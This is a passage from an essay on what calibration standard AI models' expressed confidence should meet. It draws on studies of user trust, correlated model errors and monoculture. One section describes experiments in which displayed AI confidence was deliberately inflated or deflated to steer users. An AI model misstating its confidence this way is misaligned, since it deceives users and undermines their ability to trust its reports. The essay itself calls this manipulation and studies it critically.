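These habits give defenders of human parity a stronger argument than the replacement argument. After years of hearing "I'm sure" from people who turned out to be wrong, listeners no longer take it as a guarantee. Users will therefore interpret the phrase correctly if a model uses it as loosely as people do, but they will underestimate what a more careful model knows.

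Suppose people who say "I'm sure" are right 80% of the time, people who say "I think so" are right 60% of the time, and listeners have learned both figures. A model tells a user that a museum is open on Mondays, and it has an 80% chance of being right. If it says "I'm sure", the user will correctly infer an 80% chance. If it says "I think so" because "sure" seems too strong, the user will infer 60%. A user who would make the trip at anything above 70% will then stay home, though they would have gone if they had known the real chance.

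This is a good argument, but it supports less than it seems to. If listeners take "I'm sure" to mean 80%, a model that says it with an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, so the same wording satisfies both human parity and ideal calibration. Developers can use the argument to choose words for an 80% chance, but it doesn't justify a gap between the probability users infer and how often the model is right.

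The choice between the two standards matters when listeners discount confident speech by the wrong amount. Suppose people who say "I'm sure" are right 80% of the time, but listeners take it to mean 90%. Those speakers mislead listeners by ten points, and so does a model that copies them. The case for holding models only to the human standard therefore depends on the empirical assumption that listeners already discount confident speech by about the right amount and apply the same discount to models.

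### Do listeners discount enough?

Sah and colleagues' second study suggests that listeners often discount unproven confidence too little, even when the speaker is human. Participants who got no feedback rated the confident adviser's credibility at 3.54, well below the 4.41 given by those who knew their confident adviser was accurate. Yet both groups moved their estimates equally far towards the adviser. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found, however, that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself is highly certain.

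The premise also requires people to treat a model's confidence as they would a person's. The cleanest test changes only the label on the advice. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) gave more than 1,100 crowdworkers equivalent suggestions labeled as coming from either an AI or a group of other people. Whether participants heeded a suggestion depended on whether they thought people or AI did better at that task. Those who heeded it used it in much the same way whichever label it had. This partly supports the premise, but it also means that users' opinions of AI can outweigh anything they have learned about confident people.

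Conversation may widen the difference. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), participants discussed reasoning questions by text message with either a language model or another person. They trusted the model's advice 83% of the time and the person's 65% of the time. The human advisers wrote their own messages, so participants may have trusted the models more because the models argued better. That would still be a problem for the premise, because listeners who discount an ordinary person's arguments enough to protect themselves may not discount a more persuasive speaker's arguments enough.

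### What users believe about a model's answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers compared these estimates with how often the answers were right and with the models' token probabilities, which participants couldn't see.

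Users generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Some of this may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They included many on which the models were unsure, to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have overestimated it on this set, just as trick questions can make quiz-takers look overconfident.

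The choice of questions is a much less likely explanation for the participants' poor resolution. A wide range of difficulty ought to make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart, and token probabilities did separate them fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The AUROC for the participants' estimates was only about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. A uniform discount can't fix this, because a user who lowers their confidence in every chatbot answer by 20 points may get the average accuracy right and still not know which answers to doubt.

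In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. The shortest, at about nine words, contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", while the long explanations from GPT-3.5 were typically 115 words. Participants trusted longer explanations more but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Length therefore adds to assertiveness, and a standard that covered only phrases like "definitely" and "probably" would miss this effect.

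Participants also judged answers that began "I am not sure" clearly less likely to be correct than those that began "I am somewhat sure", and judged those that began "I am sure" most likely to be correct. The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its token probability by keeping only the ratings of explanations that fit, such as an unsure explanation of an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In this subset, users' beliefs were better calibrated and had better resolution for all three models. Hedging more on low-probability answers made users' beliefs more accurate, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the discounting argument.

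No participant used a model that used this wording throughout, and the researchers tuned the cut-offs between the three levels of wording on the same data, though they report that the exact settings mattered little. The better-matched wording also didn't help participants choose better answers, because they knew too little to improve on the models. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Outside an experiment, a user who is warned that an answer is uncertain can look it up or ask someone else.

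### Strong words in different languages

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) examines both how models express confidence and how people respond to it. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models were prompted to include an expression of confidence in each answer to 7,494 multiple-choice questions, in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Human raters judged how strong GPT-4o's expressions were, and classifiers trained on their ratings judged the rest. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. Across all five languages, 49% of the smaller Llama model's strongly worded answers were wrong.

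GPT-4o's record compares reasonably well with the 20% error rate of people who say they are absolutely certain, although the questions were different. The smaller Llama model would fail any parity standard that compares how often models and people are right when they use the same words.

To study listeners, the researchers recruited people who spoke English and one other language. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

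| | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Strongly worded answers that people relied on | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

Rathi and colleagues call the last column the risk of overreliance. It is only a rough guide, because errors and reliance were measured on different sets of questions. Relying on an answer also isn't necessarily a mistake. If English answers worded this strongly are right 89% of the time, someone who relies on two thirds of them and looks up the rest may be too cautious.

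The Japanese results are better evidence about discounting. GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, whose speakers also tend to hedge, and 59% of its expressions of confidence in that language were weak. But bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. They seem to have recognised that a Japanese "I think" is often conventional and adjusted for it. So listeners apply habits learned from people to models, as the parity argument requires. A developer that translated an English hedge word for word into Japanese would convey a different level of confidence.

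People relied on answers with no expression of confidence even more than on strongly worded ones. Deleting every "definitely" from a model's answers could therefore make users trust it more. A calibration standard has to cover plain statements too, because users don't treat them as neutral.

### Whether users learn

Users who discount wrongly at first might improve with practice. Jones and colleagues tested this by having people discuss five questions in turn with an adviser. In some conditions the model always argued for the right answer, and in others always for the wrong one. Each question had two options, and they were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got only 47% right.

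When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, and across the experiments a model's record made no reliable difference to how often it persuaded them. Trust tended to start high and fall only when participants saw evidence of mistakes.

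Five conversations are far fewer than a regular user has in a week, and few real assistants are wrong every time. Still, feedback mattered, as Sah and colleagues also found with human advisers. This suggests that the discounting premise is more plausible for subjects where users soon learn whether an answer was right. A programmer finds out within seconds that a suggested command doesn't work, but someone who asks whether a mole looks harmless, or whether a clause in a lease is enforceable, may not find out for years.

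Better models can slow this learning. If a model's firm answers are wrong one time in 50 and a user checks one in ten, the user will find a mistake about once every 500 answers. Axios, in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, raises the possibility that people will stop checking altogether once models are right often enough. That might be reasonable for questions about museum hours, but a user who has stopped checking those answers may not start again when asking about a suspicious mole on their skin.

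### Should the standard apply to words or beliefs?

A model can hedge accurately and still mislead users if they overlook the hedge in a long, fluent explanation. The model would pass a standard that judged only its wording. But a developer can't be responsible for every belief its users form. Someone convinced that chatbots always lie may treat a well-founded 95% as 50%, however the model words it.

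A sensible middle course is to judge a model by what a typical reader would believe after reading the whole answer. Implied probability already works this way, and the evidence from users shows that to measure it properly, we should show readers complete answers of normal length in their own language, including answers without hedges. A model can fail this test even if a language expert could defend every sentence it wrote.

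But once the test includes listeners' beliefs, developers may be tempted to have models express whatever confidence has the best effect. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports a test of this approach. Participants judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or a person's income level. They gave an answer, saw advice with a stated confidence level, and could then revise their answer. The advice was presented as coming from an AI, but it was the average of earlier participants' answers and was right about 80% of the time.

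People made too little use of this advice. On paintings, it raised their accuracy from 63.7% to 75.5%, and on incomes from 70.1% to 73.6%, so they would have done better to copy it every time. The researchers built a statistical model of how people respond to advice and used it to find a better way to display the confidence. Their formula takes the true log-odds $x$ of the recommended answer, which is the logarithm of the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, and displays

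$$\text{shown confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha x+\beta)}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the display shows the original confidence unchanged. Raising $\beta$ to 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so 60% becomes 80% and 80% becomes 92%. The recommended answer stays the same but looks more certain. In tests with new participants, exaggerated advice led to better final judgments than the roughly calibrated original.

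The obvious objection to this method is that it manipulates the user. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that it can mislead people, and say it isn't suitable for practical use. The discounting argument also recommends choosing words for their effect on the listener, but "I'm sure" has no numerical meaning apart from how people use and understand it. If everyone hears it as 80%, saying it when the chance is 80% deceives nobody. "92%" has a fixed meaning, so a model that displays it when the chance is 80% makes a false statement, even if a sceptical listener ends up believing the truth.

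Users also differ in how they read stated confidence. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right, half its users take its figures at face value, and the other half subtract 15 points. If the model displays 80%, the sceptics believe 65%. If the developer makes it display 95% to correct for this, the sceptics believe 80%, but the trusting users now believe 95%. The exaggeration has moved the 15-point error from the sceptics to the trusting users. If the practice becomes known, the trusting users have good reason to become sceptics too.

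Users also don't always need the same correction. Vodrahalli's participants trusted good advice too little, while Steyvers and colleagues' participants mostly trusted the models too much. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a benefit from understating confidence. In that experiment, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous, practised with predictions from a 94% accurate system, and then took a test without it. One group saw cautious probabilities that understated the system's accuracy, another saw well-calibrated ones, and a third saw only its verdicts. Only the first group's calibration improved, with the miscalibration part of the Brier score falling from 0.063 to 0.041. That group became less confident in general but did not learn to recognise which cells were hard to judge.

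Exaggerating confidence can therefore improve the decision a user is making now, while understating it can improve decisions the user later makes alone. A developer that adjusts the figure for the user's benefit has to choose between these benefits, usually without asking the user. The 2026 paper rejects covert misreporting and recommends keeping the calibrated probability available and making any altered version explicit. For example, a training course could show students a deliberately cautious figure if it labelled the figure as a teaching aid.

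### Fitting confidence to what the listener knows

A model's confidence can be made more useful to a particular listener without becoming false. People usually have their own opinion before they hear a model's. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that in that situation, even a perfectly calibrated model can make the best decisions practically impossible to find.

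In an invented example, a doctor must decide whether to treat each of 400 patients. Before seeing the model's estimate, the doctor is doubtful about half of them and fairly sure the other half would benefit. The table shows how many patients in each group of 100 would actually benefit.

| | Model says 40% | Model says 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is doubtful | 65 | 30 |
| Doctor is fairly sure | 15 | 90 |

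The model is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of benefiting would benefit, as would 120 of the 200 to whom it gives 60%. The best policy is to treat only the two groups in which 65 and 90 patients would benefit, which gets 310 of the 400 decisions right. But no reasonable doctor would follow this policy, because it means treating patients they are doubtful about when the model's estimate is 40% but not when it is 60%. A doctor who never becomes less willing to treat as their own confidence or the model's rises can get at most 280 right, by treating only the patients about whom both are more confident.

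The model is calibrated on average across the doctor's levels of confidence but not within each one. A form of multicalibration that defines groups by the listener's own confidence would fix this. The model would then give 65%, 30%, 15% and 90% for the four groups, and a doctor who treated everyone above 50% would get all 310 decisions right. The model stays calibrated, and higher confidence from either party no longer goes with a lower chance of benefit. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this property human-aligned calibration. It is compatible with ideal calibration, which already requires someone to choose the groups.

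The evidence that aligning an adviser's confidence with people's own helps in practice is limited so far. The two researchers reanalysed 15,063 judgments by 471 Americans on the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. The adviser's confidence was best aligned with people's own on the task with photographs of cities, which was also the only task where people with advice did better than the advice alone. But the tasks differed in other ways, and the researchers urge caution until someone runs an experiment that varies the alignment within a single task.

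A further difficulty is that users usually don't tell a chatbot what they thought before asking. The chatbot could ask for their view first, but it would then have to use that view as evidence without simply agreeing with it.

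## One source consulted by very many people

A language model can advise far more people than any doctor or lawyer ever has, and when it gives one user a wrong answer, it may give the same answer to everyone else who asks. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week. DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一* reports that Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, said on 2 November 2026 that the figure was 1.2 billion.

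It is tempting to conclude that a model with such an audience must meet a stricter standard than a person. But "scale" can refer to four separate claims:

- A popular model does more harm in total than any one person could.
- Its users all make the same mistake, where separate advisers would make different ones.
- Its users find it harder to get an independent second opinion.
- Its developer can correct the mistake for everyone at once.

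The claim about total harm is the most familiar, but by itself it gives no reason for a stricter standard.

### Total harm

Suppose a million people each ask a different neighbour one question a week, and the neighbours are confidently wrong 10% of the time. The neighbours mislead 100,000 people a week. If everyone switches to a single model that is confidently wrong just as often, it misleads the same number. All the harm now has one source, but each person runs the same risk.

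This assumes, like the replacement argument, that the model only takes over questions people would have asked a neighbour. Suppose instead that, of 1,000 questions, people would have asked neighbours 600, looked up 250 in reference works that are wrong 2% of the time, and left 150 open. Without the model, they would have picked up $60 + 5 = 65$ false beliefs. If they take all 1,000 questions to the model, they pick up 100. The extra 35 come entirely from questions they would have looked up or left open. (The model also gives right answers to 135 of the questions they would have left open, so whether they are worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.)

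People seem to ask ChatGPT many questions they could have looked up. Fry said its search-type queries come to about a fifth of Google's. DoNews explains that this count includes only requests for information that trigger a web search, on subjects such as health and finance, and leaves out writing and coding. We don't know how many of these users would otherwise have used a search engine, or whether they would have found better answers there. But for questions like these, a neighbour is probably the wrong comparison for ChatGPT.

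Total harm can also rise if people believe a model more readily than a person, as participants did in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. If people trusted wrong answers at the rates found in that experiment, 83,000 out of 100,000 would believe a confident mistake from a model, and 65,000 would believe one from a neighbour.

### A thousand people, one question

Suppose a thousand people in a flooded town ask whether the tap water is safe to drink, and advice on such questions is confidently wrong 10% of the time. If each person has a separate adviser and the advisers' errors are independent, about 100 people get bad advice. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 9.5$, so the number will nearly always be between 80 and 120. If they all ask the same model and get the same answer, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 10% chance that all 1,000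 do. The average is still 100, but the standard deviation is 300.

Real advisers aren't independent, because neighbours read the same newspapers and repeat the same rumours. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two advisers' errors, the standard deviation becomes

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 \times (1 + 999\rho)}$$

If a thousand people each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the number who are wrong has a standard deviation of about 9.5. A correlation of only 0.1 between their errors raises it to 95, and a correlation of 0.4 raises it to 190. *Odds Law* (2026) converts correlation into an effective number of independent voters, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people count as only about ten independent ones. Human advisers already share many errors, and a single model is an extreme case of the same problem.

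If the harm simply adds up, a 10% chance of misleading a thousand people is as bad on average as misleading a hundred for certain. The difference in predictability also shrinks over many unrelated questions, because chance variations tend to average out. If a thousand people ask the model each of 10,000 such questions, it misleads a million people on average, with a standard deviation of only 30,000.

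The single model is worse when harm grows faster than the number of people misled. The town's hospital might cope with 100 cases of food poisoning but not with 1,000. People who got good advice can also warn the others, but when the single model is wrong, nobody has good advice to pass on. Suppose, for illustration, that harm is proportional to the square of the number misled. Independent advisers then cause an average harm of $100^2 + 90 = 10{,}090$ units, and the single model causes $0.1 \times 1000^2 = 100{,}000$, about ten times as much.

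This is a good reason to want more care from a widely used model when many people act on the same advice at once, as in emergencies and bank runs, but not when they ask what year a film came out. In the flood, a well-placed hedge could help even if the model's best guess were still wrong, because some of the thousand people would boil their water.

### Getting a second opinion

People who doubt an answer often ask someone else. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of three independent advisers is wrong 10% of the time. The chance that most of them are wrong is

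$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

The three also disagree 27% of the time, which gives the listener a reason to be careful. When they all agree, they are wrong only about once in 730 cases. Three identical answers from one model never disagree, and they are wrong 10% of the time.

For a case in between, suppose all three advisers repeat the same source on a proportion $\rho$ of questions and judge independently on the rest. The correlation between their errors is then $\rho$.

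| Correlation | Majority of three is wrong | Wrong when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| 0.4 | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Correlation most reduces the reliability of unanimous answers, which people find most reassuring. Even at a correlation of 0.1, a unanimous answer is about ten times as likely to be wrong as one from independent advisers. Adding advisers doesn't solve the problem. *Odds Law* proves that the majority stays wrong, however large the group, in situations that make each member more likely to be wrong than right. With a correlation of 0.4 in this example, the majority of a million advisers would still be wrong 4% of the time.

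### Asking the same model again

A user might ask a chatbot the same question three times and feel reassured by three matching answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how reassuring such agreement should be by having eight open models answer 1,171 problems eight times each. Two of them, from the Qwen3 family, can answer with or without reasoning at length first. Reasoning made their mistakes rarer but more repeatable. Two wrong answers to the same problem matched 19% to 77% of the time with reasoning and 10% to 65% without it, depending on the model and the set of problems.

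Taking the most common of eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors on one set of mathematics problems. On the other sets, it removed about 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors. If a quarter were typical, asking eight times would cut the error rate in the example from 10% to 7.5%, and asking three times would probably achieve less.

A model can give the same answer almost every time and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, answered difficult science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The questions were hard enough that this result is weak evidence about everyday ones. But it is a reason for developers to be cautious about basing a model's hedges on how often its answers agree.

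People have a milder version of this problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi* (2026) cites a 2008 study by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, which found that averaging several estimates from one person helps less than averaging estimates from different people. A person who wants a second opinion usually asks somebody else, and a chatbot user can likewise ask a different company's model.

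### How similar different models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of different models' mistakes. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

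| | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace (349 models) | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their departures from human ratings were also correlated. If the pattern continues, more accurate models will give users fewer wrong answers, but asking a second model will be less likely to reveal the wrong answers that remain.

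A second model may still be useful despite these percentages. If two models were each wrong on 10% of questions, independently, they would both be wrong on only 1%. If they chose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they would agree on a mistake in only 0.6% of all questions. A second opinion loses most of its value only if the models also tend to fail on the same questions. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so models may choose the same one because it is more plausible. People might choose it too, but no people took the tests.

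*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured whether models fail on the same questions. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent. Across three sets of questions, the models' votes were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones, while Kohli's figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8. People also share errors, but apparently fewer. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the majority view of 100 people defined the right answer, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

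The same problem appears in law, where people do want advice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but someone who doesn't know Colombian law can't tell which one.

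In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which raises the correlation because the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If half the outcomes were "yes" and two forecasters each tossed a coin to choose between 30% and 70%, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, even though their forecasts were unrelated. A more telling result is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

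Asking a person doesn't guarantee independence either, because that person may have asked the same chatbot. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) warns that millions of people relying on a handful of models could come to hold more uniform beliefs, but treats the direction of the effect as an open empirical question. Spiro looked for such an effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than we would expect from both moving towards the truth. This is weak reassurance, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it followed unusually skilled forecasters for only a few months after the launch.

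I think the loss of independent opinions is the best reason to hold a widely used model's hedges to a higher standard. When people consult independent advisers, disagreement is a sign that a question is hard, even if every adviser sounds certain. When everyone consults the same model, or models that fail together, people lose that sign and have only the model's expressed confidence to go by. A model that was only as well calibrated as the average person would not make up for this loss. To do so, it needs better resolution than any one person, particularly on questions that similar models tend to get wrong.

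### The hiring model and its critics

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming of a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this can do harm even when the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms hire one candidate each, going in random order. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a shared, more accurate one. Under certain conditions, each firm does best for itself by choosing the shared ranking, yet the people they hire are worse on average than if both had used their own.

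The result arises because, when both firms use the shared ranking, the firm that hires second must take the next candidate on the same list, with all the list's mistakes. Its own ranking would add new information. When the shared ranking is only slightly more accurate, losing that information can outweigh the extra accuracy. The resulting loss can be small, and was about 4% in one example with three candidates.

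This result depends on two firms being unable to hire the same person, so it doesn't carry over directly to factual advice, where any number of people can believe the same true answer. If a shared model is right about the tap water more often than the neighbours are, everyone who asks it is more likely to be right. The hiring result applies better to advice about scarce things, such as which quiet beach to visit on a bank holiday. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the possible loss and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

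Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It points out that human decision-makers make correlated errors too, and that a single algorithm can combine the information that many separate ones would use. In its simulations of hiring, a shared ranking that averaged all the firms' estimates did best, separate rankings came a close second, and an ordinary shared ranking came last. Pooling also helps with factual questions. A source that pooled the answers of a thousand independent advisers, each right 90% of the time on a two-option question, would almost never be wrong. A language model trained on text by millions of people is a little like such a pool, but only to the extent that those people made different mistakes.

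Hedden and Raghavan find another objection to monoculture more compelling, which is that people who all rely on one source may never discover its mistake. Suppose the better of two treatments for a rash had unlucky results in early trials. If everyone follows one source that recommends the other treatment, a cream, nobody produces the evidence that would correct it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, in a simple model of such choices, several separate sources are more likely to identify the better option in the long run. They add that a few people who don't follow the recommendation can be enough to solve the problem. Advice worded as "the evidence slightly favours the cream" leaves much more room for such people than "use the cream" does.

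### One correction for every user

Defenders of human parity can reply that a single source is also easier to correct. If testers find that a model is right only 80% of the time when it says "I'm sure", they can publish the figure so that users can interpret the phrase accordingly, which nobody could do for a million neighbours. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to find and remove when every decision depends on one ranking.

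Correcting a model's overconfidence is better than publishing how much users should discount its answers. Users would have to see the figure, remember it and apply it, and it could change with the subject or the next update. A developer that knows its model is ten points too sure on legal questions can train it to sound less sure.

The other part of the reply is that one correction reaches every user. This is true, but it supports a stricter standard for models, because it makes each improvement worth far more. If thresholds for acting are spread evenly, a speaker who exaggerates by $d$ costs listeners an average of $d^2/2$ per claim. Suppose that acting on a true claim leaves a listener £1 better off than acting on a false one. Reducing the exaggeration from ten points to five then saves

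$$\frac{0.10^2 - 0.05^2}{2} = 0.00375$$

pounds per claim, or about 0.4p. A neighbour who answers 20 questions a week would save listeners 7.5p a week between them, and could reasonably decide that the effort wasn't worth it. A model that answered one such question a week for each of 1.2 billion people would save them £4.5 million a week.

The number of users matters because the same work on calibration protects more people, not because a larger audience makes each answer more harmful. This is also a good reason to train bus drivers more thoroughly than car drivers. On this argument, the standard should rise with a model's audience. A hobbyist whose model has 500 users has much less reason to spend months on calibration than OpenAI does. Later improvements are also worth less, so at some stage the work would cost more than it saved. Going from two points of exaggeration to one, for example,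 would save the same 1.2 billion people a total of £180,000 a week.

A correction doesn't help people who have already acted on the old answer. Someone who skipped a doctor's appointment last month because of a chatbot's confident answer that a mole was harmless may never ask again. An update can also make calibration worse for every user at once, whereas a million neighbours giving advice won't all become more overconfident overnight. Developers can limit this risk by releasing a new version to a small share of users first, but 1% of 1.2 billion users is still 12 million people. They should therefore measure its calibration before anyone outside the company uses it.

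## Whether a stricter rule for machines is an unfair double standard

Nobody measures a neighbour's calibration before she may give advice. A rule that made developers measure a model's, and then held it to a smaller error than people make, would treat the same sentence differently depending on who produced it. Critics of such a rule can argue as follows:

1. Like cases deserve like standards.
2. A model's assertion is like a person's, because both give a listener a claim and an impression of how far to trust it.
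3. So a stricter rule for the model is arbitrary.

The complaint dates back at least to a 1947 lecture by Alan Turing. Logicians had shown that, for certain systems of logic, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine built to do this without error must sometimes give no answer, and critics of machine intelligence thought a mathematician would eventually find one. Turing replied that engineers could let the machine give occasional wrong answers instead. He said that mathematicians also blunder when they try new methods, but we overlook it and give them another chance, whereas "the machine would probably be allowed no mercy". He asked for "fair play" for machines. Estrada (2017), in *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots*, reads this as a protest against a double standard, in which we judge machines more harshly than people at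 the same task.

Turing was objecting to a demand for infallibility, though, and no calibration standard requires it. If a model is wrong about 30% of the claims it sounds 70% sure of, it is perfectly calibrated on those claims. Turing added that the theorems leave open how much intelligence a machine might show if it "makes no pretense at infallibility". Hedging when it is likely to be wrong is one way for a model to acknowledge that it is fallible.

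The plea for fair play has more force against unfair tests. Estrada points out that people who try Turing's imitation game often question the machine with such hostility that an intelligent person would fail too. If testers gave models trick questions and people ordinary ones, the models would look more overconfident than they are. Fair play therefore requires giving both the same questions and scoring them the same way, but that doesn't settle whether both should need the same score to pass.

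### Who is treated unfairly?

Even if a stricter standard for models were arbitrary, it isn't obvious whom it would be unfair to. It would be unfair to a model only if it set back the model's interests, and it's hard to see what interest a model could have in saying "definitely" rather than "probably". Estrada also doesn't think that every failure of fair play is wrong. We might reasonably expect driverless cars to meet stricter safety standards than human drivers. On this view, a double standard needs an explanation but may well have a good one.

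The better objection to a stricter rule for machines is that it can harm users, which would make it bad policy even if it were fair to chatbots. Suppose a bank answers customers' questions through its staff, who are overconfident by 10 points, and through a chatbot, which is overconfident by 5. A regulator then limits chatbots to 3 points and leaves the staff alone, so the bank switches the chatbot off and customers rely on the staff. If the confidence levels at which customers act are spread evenly, their average loss from exaggeration is half the square of the overconfidence, so it quadruples from 0.00125 to 0.005 per claim.

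The bank could also complain, since the regulator has penalised it for choosing the better adviser. Both complaints are about what the rule does to people, and anyone answering them has to show that the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

### Why the speaker matters as well as the sentence

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) gives the fullest answer, though it is mainly about false statements rather than confidence. It argues that AI should meet higher standards than people because the pressures that keep people truthful affect AI only weakly, and because high standards would be less burdensome for AI.

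The paper takes its list of pressures from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who held that four things control behaviour: law, social norms, the market and the physical world. Many laws against falsehood depend on an intention to deceive, which is hard to attribute to a model, so a court would have to pursue people who never chose the words. Someone caught lying risks losing friends and their reputation, but such losses needn't deter a model, and whoever deployed it can say that the lie was an accident. A person who wants to spread lies on a large scale normally needs helpers, any of whom might expose the scheme, while a model can do it without them. Only the physical world limits lying much as before, because people can still check some claims for themselves, such as whether it's raining.

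Evans and colleagues then give four reasons why high standards would cost less for AI:

- **Ability.** Avoiding all careless falsehoods is very hard for people. Even scientists and lawyers speaking in court, who have trained for it, still slip. AI has overtaken experts in many fields and may do so here.
- **Design.** A developer might build a system that can't break the rule even when its owner tells it to. Society has no such control over people.
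- **Checking.** Developers can test a model before release and keep records of what it says afterwards. Doing the same to a person would mean constant surveillance.
- **Free speech.** People need some freedom to say false things, partly to protect their privacy and partly because a body that polices speech can do great damage if it falls into the wrong hands. A rule that covers only AI leaves people free to say what they like.

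The argument about weak pressures doesn't by itself justify a stricter standard. If fines and gossip don't affect a chatbot, legislators could make its developer liable for the same errors we would hold against a person, without reducing the amount of error allowed. The argument about costs does support a stricter standard. If a model can be more careful than a person at little expense, its users benefit and nobody loses much. It is fair to expect more of a speaker who can more easily take care, just as we expect a sighted person, but not a blind one, to warn us about a hole in the pavement.

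### Negligent falsehoods

No system can avoid every false statement, so Evans and colleagues propose that AI should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that were unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Strictly, these are *suspected* falsehoods, because the people judging them may not know the truth either.

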